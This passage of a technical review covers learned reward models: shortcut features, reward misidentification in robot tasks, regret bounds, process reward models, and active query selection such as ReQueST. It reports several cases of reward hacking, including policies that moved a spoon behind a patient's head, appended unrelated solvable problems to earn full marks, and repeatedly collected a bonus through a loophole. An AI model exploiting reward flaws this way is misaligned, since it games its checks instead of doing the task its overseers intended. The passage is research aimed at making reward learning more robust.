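The model was still useful in a new grid with goal blocks in both corners. It predicted about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly less than 0 when it wasn't. Nearly every prediction was wrong, but reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one, and policies trained on these predictions earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, an agent trained on these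 predictions would head for that object and earn nothing.

They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game *Seaquest*. Blurring parts of the screen showed that the reward model relied most on the score display, which changes when the reward does. In *Breakout* the displayed score changes one step later, so it doesn't help predict the current reward, and that model relied mainly on the ball. Removing the score from the screen left the *Breakout* predictions unchanged but made the *Seaquest* predictions much noisier. A policy trained on the noisy predictions averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward without the display. With the display, the averages were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward was a poor substitute there too.

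These experiments are good evidence that a model can rely on incidental features even without label errors. They are weaker evidence of how often that ruins a policy. An expert's transitions are also unusually uniform, and data from agents of mixed skill would have contained more cases where a shortcut fails. However, no agent could have produced a grid without a goal block.

### Accurate on held-out data, useless to the agent

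In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied policies trained on a learned reward, using comparisons of episodes instead of labels on single transitions. In each of three simulated robot tasks, they generated episodes by taking a skilled policy and replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared the episodes by their true reward. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 episodes. They fitted a reward network to the comparisons, trained a policy on it for a million steps, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

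| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward model gave the failing policy a higher total reward than the successful one. The agents had found behaviour that the model rewarded, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures.

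In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most episodes. In those episodes, a model that penalises the distance to the mouth gives the same rewards as one that penalises the signed difference in position. Both give −10, −5 and 0 at 10, 5 and 0 cm in front of the mouth. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the first gives −10 and the second gives +10. The network had learned something close to the signed difference, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the data, and the arm learned to fold itself up and spin.

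Tien and colleagues reduced the problem in the reaching task by removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint velocities. The policy improved as they removed more of these inputs. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the model needs the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

More data of the same kind helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. On a fourth task, making a simulated animal run, larger datasets produced a reward model that no longer scored the worse policy higher, probably because the true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed.

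They also tested comparisons with errors. The simulated person now chose the better of two episodes with a probability that rose with the difference in true reward, so most mistakes fell on close pairs. Just under 3% of the comparisons were wrong in the datasets for which the paper gives a figure. The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one with EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that can't change the best policy. EPIC depends on which transitions are used, so they computed it once on the reward model's training data and once on the data from the agent's own training.

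| Feeding task | Distance on training data | Distance on the agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with label errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Trained without label errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |

The models trained with errors were closer to the true reward on the training data than those trained without them, but further from it on the agent's data. Choosing between them on data like the training data would therefore have favoured the wrong one. However, the gaps are only about 0.03, and each figure is an average over three random seeds. Network size produced the same reversal. The larger network had a distance of 0.210 on the training data, compared with 0.233 for the smaller one, but 0.707 on the agent's data, compared with 0.598. Hiding some of the inputs that determine the true reward produced no reversal. It raised the distance on the training data from 0.165 to 0.684, so the problem was clearly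 visible there.

### Low error without low regret

A reward model can have high test accuracy and still lead to a failing policy in tasks other than the three robot tasks, because low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. The resulting loss of true reward is usually measured as *regret*, the expected true reward of the best policy, or of another comparison policy, minus that of the policy in use.

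Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove this for a language model that answers a prompt with the help of an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the original language model. Let $C$ be the *coverage coefficient* of the comparison policy: for each of its answers, take how many times more often it gives that answer than the original model does, and average this ratio over its answers. Their theorem states that for every method of choosing answers, and every achievable value of $C$ from 16 upwards, there is a true reward and a reward model with error at most $\varepsilon^2$ for which

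$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With a typical error of 0.01 and $C$ at 2,500, the regret can be at least 0.125, more than twelve times the typical error.

A small example shows why no method can guarantee low regret. Suppose the original model gives 100 kinds of answer equally often and the reward model scores them all 0.5, but 99 kinds are truly worth 0.5 and one is worth 1. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the typical error is 0.05. Under any method, at least one kind of answer appears at most 1% of the time. If that is the kind worth 1, the expected true reward is at most 0.505, and the regret is at least 0.495.

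Such a case exists by the theorem, but it may not be common. The theorem is about a single choice of answer, but an agent that acts over many steps can't have a better general guarantee, because a one-step episode is a special case.

A guarantee is possible again if the comparison policy's behaviour is reasonably common in the data on which the reward model is accurate, which keeps $C$ small, and if the method limits how far it moves away from that data. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled answers limits this movement crudely, because it can't make any answer more than $N$ times as frequent as it was under the original model. The average error on the chosen answers is therefore at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. If the comparison policy gives no answer more than 20 times as often as the original model, for example, an $N$ somewhat above 20 is enough to compete with it, and Huang and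 colleagues prove that the regret is then small whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The guarantee no longer holds if $N$ is much larger.

They obtain a better one by maximising the predicted reward minus a penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\hat r] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C_p - 1)$$

where $C_p$ is the coverage coefficient of the new policy $p$ itself. With $\beta$ near $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best that any method can promise up to the size of the constant. The designer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$, however, and has to tune $\beta$ by experiment.

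More labels won't necessarily help if they keep covering the same transitions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four options and a linear reward whose two relevant features have true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
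| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

A person makes $n$ comparisons, all but one of them between options 1 and 2. These options differ only in the second feature, so only the remaining comparison, between options 2 and 3, provides evidence about the first weight. Under the usual model of comparisons, the person prefers the worse option in that comparison with probability 0.27. If they do, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the agent chooses option 1 or 2, with a regret of at least 1.0 relative to option 4. After allowing for chance in the other comparisons, the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n$.

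Zhu and colleagues propose fixing this with pessimism, which means judging each option by the lowest reward still plausible given the data. Options 1 and 2 then score low, because their rewards depend on the first weight, which is almost unknown. Option 4 depends only on the second weight, which the other $n-1$ comparisons determine well. The regret of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

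This proof doesn't extend directly to neural networks. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that it requires a limit on the size of the rewards, which a network's rewards may exceed. Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest approximations for networks, such as keeping the new policy close to the original one.

### Process reward models on new problems

A process reward model has to score unfamiliar transitions when the problems change, the solutions get longer or a stronger language model writes them. The evidence on small changes is encouraging. *Let's Verify Step by Step* tested its human-labelled model on 224 questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams released after the pretraining data was collected, and the model kept its advantage in choosing among 100 candidate solutions. The paper claims only that the model tolerates "a modest amount of distribution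 shift", which is fair, since exam questions in physics and calculus still lead to short mathematical solutions.

Larger changes of subject give mixed results. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared process reward models trained on automatically labelled mathematics with models trained on final results. The process models were better on mathematics at every size. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the process model with 32 billion parameters did better than the final-result model of the same size, and the one with 9 billion did worse. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the larger process model did worse and the smaller one did better. This looks more like a lack of transfer than consistent harm. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists separate models for finance, code security and web agents, which suggests that developers don't rely on transfer either.

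Harder problems of a familiar type may be less of an obstacle. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that process reward models, used as evaluators, can help a policy progress from easy problems to hard ones. The more recent *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had less favourable results. It used a language model as judge to supply step-level rewards without an answer key. On the full set of MATH training problems, the resulting policy matched one trained with the key. On the 1,758 problems that the original policy solved in at most three of eight attempts, it improved but did worse than the policy trained with the key. The judge wasn't fitted to human labels, so this is only indirect evidence about models that are.

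One possible reason is that the scores depend on something other than what the labels were meant to measure. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) recorded whether each solution's final answer was right and, separately, how valid its steps were, as judged by human raters who had software to check calculations. The scores of two process reward models, one of them trained on PRM800K, matched the correctness of the final answer more closely than the validity of the steps. In easy training problems, right answers and valid steps mostly occur together, as the lit lamp and the goal do, but on harder problems one occurs without the other more often.

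How the labels are produced also affects how well a reward model generalises. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaced labels from sampled continuations with automatic labels that score steps higher when they move the language model towards the right answer. Training on the new labels improved error detection on ProcessBench, both on problem sets like the training data and on others. Some apparent failures to generalise may therefore be due to faults in the labels that only show on harder material.

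A different problem arises when a reward model trained on labels from a weaker language model guides a stronger one. The reward model has learned to give low scores to correct steps after which the weaker model usually failed, so it steers the stronger model towards solutions that the weaker one could have finished. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports smaller gains when the training solutions came from a weaker model, and suggests this explanation. Its reward models could still guide a stronger model, but the paper also reports reward hacking.

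There is less direct evidence on longer solutions. Multiplying the step scores already penalises long solutions, and unfamiliar problems can make the penalty much larger. If correct steps score 0.95 instead of 0.99, the score of a correct forty-step solution drops from 0.67 to 0.13. Extra length can also help the policy. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned to follow a failed answer with an unrelated problem that they could solve, and a reward model that read the whole response gave it full marks. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

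## Choosing which transitions to label next

In the example of the lamp that lit up whenever the agent was in the goal, labelling one transition where the lamp is lit but the agent is elsewhere corrects an error that a million ordinary labels would not. Someone has to find or construct that transition before a person can judge it. It could come from random behaviour, the current agent's behaviour, or behaviour that an algorithm synthesises for labelling.

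Random behaviour doesn't depend on the reward model, but it covers little ground. In the room with the trap, the agent moves at most 0.01 per step, so 1,000 steps in random directions typically take it no more than about 0.3 from its starting point, while the opposite corner is 1.4 away.

Labelling the current agent's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did, concentrates the labels on the transitions the agent visits. But the agent avoids transitions the model scores badly, so if the model wrongly gives a safe shortcut a low reward, the agent doesn't take it and nobody corrects the score. The agent also has to fall into a trap before a person can label that transition.

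Synthesised behaviour has neither limitation, because the agent only has to imagine the transition. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), the algorithm Reddy and colleagues tested in the room, produces its queries this way.

### How ReQueST constructs a query

ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, which in the experiments came mostly from random policies. The model $p_\phi$ scores a trajectory $\tau$ by how likely its starting state is, and how likely each later state is given the state and action before it. On a logarithmic scale these scores add up:

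$$\log p_\phi(\tau) = \text{constant} + \log p_\phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The ideal query would maximise the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent would perform after deployment once it had learned from the answer. Computing this is infeasible, because it requires an average over all possible trajectories under the best policy for the updated reward model. The algorithm also doesn't know where the agent will be deployed. Reddy and colleagues therefore use four simpler aims, each with its own score $J(\tau)$:

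- *Disagreement*, $J_u$, is the ensemble's disagreement, averaged over the trajectory's transitions.
- *High predicted reward*, $J_+$, is the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory. It looks for behaviour that the model wrongly considers good.
- *Low predicted reward*, $J_-$, is the same sum with its sign reversed. It adds unsafe transitions, which are rare in ordinary data.
- *Novelty*, $J_n$, is higher the further the trajectory's states are from those that people have already labelled.

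The algorithm measures novelty as the average of $-e^{-d}$ over all pairs of a new state and a labelled state, where $d$ is the distance between them. A pair of identical states contributes −1 and a pair at distance 1 contributes −0.37, so maximising the average pushes the query away from the labelled data.

Disagreement is useful when the networks have filled a gap in the data differently. In the lamp example, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so each network keeps the difference between its starting weights. A network that starts with weights of −0.2 for the goal and 0.2 for the lamp ends at 0.3 and 0.7, and one that starts with the reverse ends at 0.7 and 0.3. For a lit lamp with the agent elsewhere, they predict 0.7 and 0.3, and this disagreement shows that the transition needs a label. If all the networks start near zero, they all predict about 0.5, so the transition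 can't be found by looking for disagreement. It could still be found by looking for novelty, since no labelled transition has a lit lamp with the agent away from the goal.

For each aim, ReQueST searches for the trajectory

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

The second term penalises unrealistic behaviour, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one candidate has a disagreement of 0.37 and a log-probability of −50, and another has 0.20 and −5. The first scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0, but when $\lambda$ is 0.01 their scores are −0.13 and 0.15, so the second scores higher. For images, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers (32 for the car-racing game), and gradient ascent changes those numbers instead of the pixels.

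ReQueST starts with a small set of labelled demonstrations, which can be clumsy. It then generates one trajectory for each aim, and the user labels every transition in these trajectories. ReQueST retrains all four networks on everything collected so far, then repeats the process until the user is satisfied with the model's predictions.

### The false reward beyond the goal

In the room, the demonstrations went from the lower left corner to the goal. They contained neutral transitions near the corner and good ones further up and to the right, so the first reward models predicted that continuing in that direction was good too.

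For example, suppose a simple classifier's logit for "good" after training is $20(x - 0.35)$, where $x$ is the agent's position along the diagonal. The probability of "good" is then 0.27 at $x = 0.30$, just before the goal, and 0.73 at $x = 0.40$, inside it. At $x = 0.90$ the probability is above 0.9999, so the classifier is most confident far from any labelled transitions.

ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner for this reason. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which revealed the false reward and provided the labels to remove it. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal and the low-reward queries inside the trap. Cabi and colleagues had corrected their robots' reward delusions through a similar cycle, but they had to train and run a policy before they could see what was wrong.

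The other aims were useful in different ways, depending on the task. Reddy and colleagues removed each aim in turn to measure its contribution. Besides the room and the racing game, they used a digit-recognition task in which the query is an image and the label is the digit it shows. That task has no sequence of rewards, so they used only disagreement and novelty there.

| Aim | Queries in the room | Queries in the racing game | Effect of removing it |
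|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Edges of the goal and trap | Driving to the edge of the road and slowing down | Worse on digits and in the room |
| High reward | Upper right corner, later the goal | Driving along the road and turning | No loss in the room |
| Low reward | The trap | Leaving the road as fast as possible | Largest loss in the racing game |
| Novelty | Corners of the room | Standing still | Worse on digits at first, better later |

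Novelty queries stopped helping on digits because they became repetitive: they looked like the same few digits, even though they were far from the labelled images by the distance measure. Leaving out high-reward queries caused no loss in the room, but this doesn't mean they are useless there, since queries chosen for the other three aims could also place labels beyond the goal.

### Results with simulated labellers

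The main comparison was with two methods that can label only real behaviour in the training environment. One gets this behaviour from an agent that maximises the current predicted reward, and the other gets it from random actions. In the room, the agent always started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner at test time, so it had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

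ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Neither alternative learned to recognise any unsafe states. Their agents never completed the task from the new corner and crashed in 75% of the tests. The reward-maximising agent could have discovered the false reward by walking past the goal, but probably had little reason to leave a place where the model already predicted a high reward.

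In the digit experiment, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST again did much better than the alternatives, because they never obtained labels for the digits in the test. ReQueST also had the advantage that its image generator had been trained on unlabelled images of all ten digits.

The racing game had the same starting conditions in training and testing, but ReQueST still earned more true reward than the alternatives. They produced repetitive driving that rarely left the road, so their reward models couldn't reliably distinguish good, neutral and unsafe transitions.

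Part of the improvement came from being able to query any state. Reddy and colleagues tested this by sampling queries at random from the environment model, without any of the four aims. In the room, this meant choosing positions uniformly across the floor, so some queries eventually landed in the trap. ReQueST learned faster than random sampling in the room and on digits, and did significantly better in the racing game. The aims therefore saved labels in all three tasks, but the other methods failed in the room mostly because of limits on the states they could query.

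Programs with access to the true answer supplied all the labels in these experiments, and each result is an average over only three random seeds. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as labelling real behaviour, or worse, both in the room and on digits. If the agent will face the same situations after deployment as in training, real behaviour already has the right distribution, and labels on imagined situations are partly wasted.

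### Queries that people can't judge

Synthesizing queries was unusually easy in the room. Reddy and colleagues programmed the environment's dynamics instead of learning them, set $\lambda$ to 0, and limited each query to a single transition from the starting corner to any position. A query could therefore show the agent jumping from one corner to the other, which would normally take at least 141 steps. The jump didn't affect the labels because the program that supplied them used only the transition's end position, but a human labeler might reasonably ask how the agent got there.

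In the room, the only alternative Reddy and colleagues tried was requiring every transition to follow the dynamics. A one-step query can then reach no further than 0.01 from the starting corner, so it can't include the trap. They describe this comparison as a sanity check with a known outcome, so it isn't evidence that unrealistic queries are better in general. On digits, they tried a range of penalties, and a moderate one worked best.

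In the racing game, the videos were incomprehensible even with a large penalty, so the researchers started each query from a real recorded state and let the learned dynamics determine everything that followed. This strict version also gave the best results in the game. Its queries had less extreme scores on the four aims, but their states were more like those the agent would meet.

The whole method therefore depends on a good environment model, which may be harder to obtain than the labels. Although the queries themselves put nobody at risk, collecting the model's training data can be dangerous, because random exploration may crash a real robot many times before the first query. Reddy and colleagues point out that one environment model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the effort of training it, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random exploration.

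More recent environment models can generate realistic video. *Ctrl-World* (2025) generates videos of robot behaviour by slightly perturbing a policy's actions, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. The attempts labelled successful then become training examples for the policy. People can evidently label synthesised behaviour, but the perturbations only make the attempts more varied and don't target the gaps in a reward model. If the video shows a successful grasp that would slip in reality, even a careful person will label it a success.

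### Choosing steps of reasoning

Candidate solutions are much easier to produce than robot behaviour, since a language model can write a thousand of them for one problem. The hard part is deciding which ones people should grade. For the second phase of PRM800K, *Let's Verify Step by Step* chose what it calls "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer. Unless the automatic answer check is wrong, the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. They are high-reward queries, but a program can confirm the mistake before anyone labels the steps.

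Ten rounds of this selection lowered the share of labelled solutions that ended in the right answer from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second.

The researchers couldn't afford to collect a second human-labelled dataset without selection, so they measured the benefit of selection using labels from a large reward model. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of those left, whether right or wrong. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The benefit seemed to shrink when they chose 200 of the 1,000, probably because they could no longer be very selective or choose a very varied set.

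They also tried retraining the selector between rounds, as they had done with human labels. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. Repeated rounds are a sensible response to a changing model, but this experiment does not support the ten rounds used with human labelers.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select solutions by uncertainty instead and don't need to know the final answer. Their model has many output heads on one shared language model. They send a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average probability for the more likely verdict is below 0.95 or the standard deviation across heads exceeds 0.005. The first condition catches steps where the heads are unsure overall, and the second catches steps where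 they differ. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone, and adding heads helped up to about 32.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, a model trained on half of the labels, chosen by this method, reached an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench, matching a model trained on all of them. With 62.5% of the labels, the F1 was 68.0. From more than a million further solutions, the method kept 563,030 for labelling, and the final model reached an F1 of 75.0. In a separate test with equal numbers of new labels, solutions from the selected set also produced a better model than solutions from the whole pool.

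A language model, QwQ-32B, supplied all of these labels. Halving the number of labels might not halve the work for human graders. If the uncertain solutions take twice as long to check, the graders save no time.

Random selection can also be hard to beat when there are plenty of labels. Li and colleagues trained two base models on a random 5% of their automatically labelled solutions. One reached an F1 of 63.3, close to its 65.1 on the full data, while the other fell from 65.6 to 53.5. Choosing the 5% by quality score raised these results to 64.5 and 64.4 respectively. That score depends on the labels, so using it saves training computation but no labelling. To save labels, a designer has to predict which solutions contain both right and wrong steps, and only 7.67% of the solutions in this dataset did.

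*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies selection to data-analysis agents and concentrates on informative boundary cases. A language model labels the steps, and a manual check of 100 labels found 86% accurate. The error rate may be higher on the cases closest to the boundary, which the selection favours.

### Hard questions get worse answers

Experiments with simulated labellers probably overstate the benefit of labelling transitions the model is uncertain about, because those transitions often confuse people too. The information in a label is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, minus the part that comes from the person's own inconsistency. If a model gives "good" and "not good" equal probability, a perfectly reliable label supplies 1 bit of information, but a label that is wrong 30% of the time supplies only 0.12 bits.

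If the model assigns a clearer transition a 0.9 probability of being good, and people mislabel it 2% of the time, its label supplies 0.38 bits. That is three times as much as the label on the transition the model is most uncertain about. A selection rule that ignores human error would choose the more uncertain transition, even though its label is less informative.

*Mutual information* accounts for this, and robot researchers commonly use it to choose pairs of behaviours for people to compare, but it doesn't always work well either. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared ways of choosing queries in simulation. Reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 queries chosen at random, 563 chosen by mutual information and 413 chosen by the paper's own method, Boundary Lookahead. At two minutes per query, Boundary Lookahead would save about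 18 hours compared with random selection. But as the number of dimensions grew, mutual information lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random selection. The paper also reports that active selection helped more when answers were noisier. This doesn't contradict the example above, because noise affects random queries too, but simulated noise may not concentrate on the transitions that people find hardest.

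Evidence from people is better for robot comparisons than for labels on single transitions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which a person attends to some features of the task and neglects others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee well away from a laptop but pay no attention to its distance from people. The usual method treats the demonstrations as evidence about both features, so its initial belief about the neglected one is misleading.

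Suppose this belief puts the weight of the neglected feature at 0 with a precision of 25, while the true weight is 0.8. If the first few answers are together equivalent to a measurement of 0.8 with the same precision, the estimate only moves to 0.4. Merker and colleagues set the precision for neglected features to zero, so the same answers would move the estimate to 0.8. They keep the demonstrations' evidence on well-taught features and hold the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The most informative queries are then about the neglected features, and the robot tells the person which features to concentrate on.

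In simulation, the corrected starting belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a study with people, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. However, the method for using explanations assumes that the person ignored every other feature when answering, so the model will misinterpret answers from someone who also reacts to a spilled drink.

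*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates both the trajectories that people compare and the environments in which they take place. It samples several plausible rewards from its current belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It also searches for an environment in which the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, for example by changing grass to gravel on a delivery robot's route. If every route in the original map crosses the same terrain, comparing those routes can't show how much a person minds gravel. Participants in the user study reported a lower mental workload with these queries, so informative queries needn't be harder to answer.

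Both methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the gaps much easier to find than with a neural network. The human studies are also about comparisons, and some depend on the true reward more than they appear to. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for example, the interface showed five volunteers the true return of each segment to help with ambiguous pairs, but that number would not be available outside the lab. The closest evidence for labels on single transitions is the later version of ReQueST that Rahtz and colleagues ran with human contractors.

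### A labelling schedule with a stopping rule

These results support mixing the sources instead of relying on one. For a robot or a game with a usable environment model, a designer could proceed as follows, adjusting the numbers to the task:

1. Label a few hundred transitions from demonstrations and random behaviour, including existing records of failures. Set aside a random sample of ordinary behaviour for testing.
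2. Train an ensemble and plan 200 labels for the next round. Take 80 from the current agent, started from as many different situations as possible, and 30 from each of ReQueST's four aims.
3. Give labellers a "can't judge" option. If they use it for more than a tenth of the synthesised queries, raise $\lambda$ or start the queries from real states.
4. Have three people independently label each disagreement query.
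5. Retrain all the networks on all the labels. In the next round, take more queries from the aims that exposed the most mistakes and fewer from those that have become repetitive.

The 80 labels on the agent's own behaviour are there in case deployment resembles training and synthesis has no advantage. For written reasoning, convincing wrong answers can replace the synthesised high-reward queries, and uncertain solutions can replace the disagreement queries. Keeping a random share and generating new candidates each round is also worthwhile, because it keeps the selected solutions a small part of a varied pool.

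Reddy and colleagues suggest stopping when the high-reward and low-reward queries match the user's own idea of good and bad behaviour, and the disagreement queries are ambiguous to the user. The three independent labels make the second condition measurable. If the networks' predictions disagree on a transition but all three people call it unsafe, the model hasn't learned something that people can easily teach it. If the people also disagree, more labels of the same kind will help little.

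A practical rule is to stop after two consecutive rounds in which people label every high-reward query good and every low-reward query unsafe, and disagree with each other on most of the disagreement queries. Two rounds contain 60 high-reward queries. If none is a false positive and the queries are independent, the false-positive rate among such queries is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Near-copies of one trajectory would be much weaker evidence, so each search should start from a different point. Any new false positive restarts the count, because a policy that maximises predicted reward may need only one to exploit.

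## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Once new queries stop exposing mistakes, someone still has to decide whether the reward model is good enough to guide an agent. Rahtz and colleagues had to make this decision when using reward sketches from real people, and they report which checks helped and which didn't. Their agent saw a 3D arena in the first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena the agent could fall off the edge, and in the other it had to avoid two red blocks.

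### What 170 hours of human work produced

The project used ReQueST's idea of labelling imagined behaviour, in five steps:

1. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 recordings.
2. The researchers trained an environment model on the recordings, which took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. It predicts the images that would follow from a given series of actions.
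3. The environment model generated 500 short videos from random actions, and a contractor spent 8 hours sketching a reward curve for each.
4. After training a first reward model, the researchers synthesised 200 more videos with very high or very low predicted reward. Two more hours of sketching followed, and then a second round of training.
5. In the real arena, the agent planned its actions. It sampled 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, predicted the images and rewards for each, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and planned again.

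Sketching took only 10 of the 170 hours. The 10 hours may be an underestimate, because the paper also gives a time of 90 seconds per sketch, which comes to 17.5 hours for 700 sketches. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches.

In the arena with the open edge, the agent ate about two of the three apples. Producing this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement-learning agent, and all of its falls happened while contractors were exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but fell at least 900 times first. It learned from the true reward, which was +1 for an apple and −1 for a fall. That weak penalty may explain part of the difference in falls, but the standard agent failed to learn at all when the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its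 episodes.

In the arena with red blocks, which was a test for a different danger, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between the blocks, so it pushed them apart and hardly ate. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the model trained on sketches. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often when the arena was small.

Rahtz and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline with the labels good, unsafe and neutral, where "good" meant eating an apple, and the resulting agent did about as well as the random one. Only about 10 of the 500 first-round videos (some 25,000 frames) showed an apple being eaten, so a classifier that never predicts "good" would be right about nearly every frame. A sketch, by contrast, gives information about every frame in which an apple is visible. The result is strong evidence against labelling only a rare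 event, but weaker evidence against categorical labels in general, since a label for "close to an apple" would have been much more common.

### Why a low test loss did not mean a good agent

The researchers kept some sketches out of training and measured the model's error on them. This test loss correlated "relatively poorly" with the agent's performance. One reason was that the test videos came from random and optimised actions, and the deployed agent visited places those videos didn't cover.

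The other reason was the way the agent used the predictions. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so an agent that maximised the predicted reward alone would walk up to an apple and stand there. To prevent this, the researchers programmed a bonus of +100, which the agent received whenever the prediction reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. Standing still at the highest predicted reward of 1 is worth at most 63 over a 100-step plan with a discount factor of 0.99, so eating the apple pays better. But the threshold makes small errors matter. Suppose an agent approaches an apple and eats it in the fourth frame:

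| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Mean squared error | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.00 | | Yes |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.0009 | No |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.028 | Yes |

Model A's error is about a thirtieth of model B's, but an agent trained with model A gets no reward for eating this apple and gets more by standing in front of it.

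The bonus also had a loophole that let the agent collect it repeatedly by turning sharply away from an apple and then looking back. Every prediction was correct, because the contractors' instructions were to draw 0 as soon as no apple was visible. A test on held-out sketches could not have exposed this fault, however many sketches it used, because the fault lay in the bonus. The researchers needed the bonus only because their network received one frame at a time and so couldn't detect that an apple had disappeared.

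Showing a person exactly what the network would receive and asking them for the label is an easy check that would have revealed the problem with the input before training. Rahtz and colleagues similarly concluded that a project should decide at the start whether the reward model needs a memory.

In the end, the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running the agent in the real arena and counting apples, which they note a real-world project couldn't do. Their results show what the method can achieve with good settings, but not that a designer could find those settings without trials in the real environment.

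### Faults that people found by looking

The researchers learned more from three manual techniques than from the test loss. To find bad sketches, they trained a small reward model and sorted the sketches by training loss. Those with the highest loss tended to have serious errors, so the team corrected them and trained again, repeating this until they found no more problems. A small network probably suits this method because it is less able to memorise a bad sketch. But the method can't find an error that all the sketches share, because the network will fit it well.

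To examine a trained reward model, a person steered through the environment model with a keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward. They could see whether the prediction rose steadily on the way to an apple, or whether it responded to the apple behind the closed gate. Rahtz and colleagues found this the most informative check, but a person had to do it for every model, so they couldn't use it to compare dozens of settings. They also tried building a small, carefully sketched test set of simple approaches to an apple, but gave up because each of their six arenas would have needed its own. They think this would have been the most principled solution if they had had more time.

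The third technique was to look at plans the agent had rejected. In one episode an apple was in view, but the agent turned round and left. One of the sampled plans led to the apple, but the agent rejected it because the predicted reward did not respond to the apple, which pointed to the reward model. The planner would have been at fault if no sampled plan had led to the apple, and the environment model if the apple had faded from the predicted images. The researchers suspect that blurred images caused most of the reward model's errors, since apples flickered in and out of view and the predictions fluctuated with them, but they couldn't rule out inconsistent sketching.

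### Tests that don't depend on a hunch

People inspecting a reward model by hand find only the problems they think to look for. The tests below are more systematic, and the table lists them in order of increasing effort.

| Test | What it requires | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
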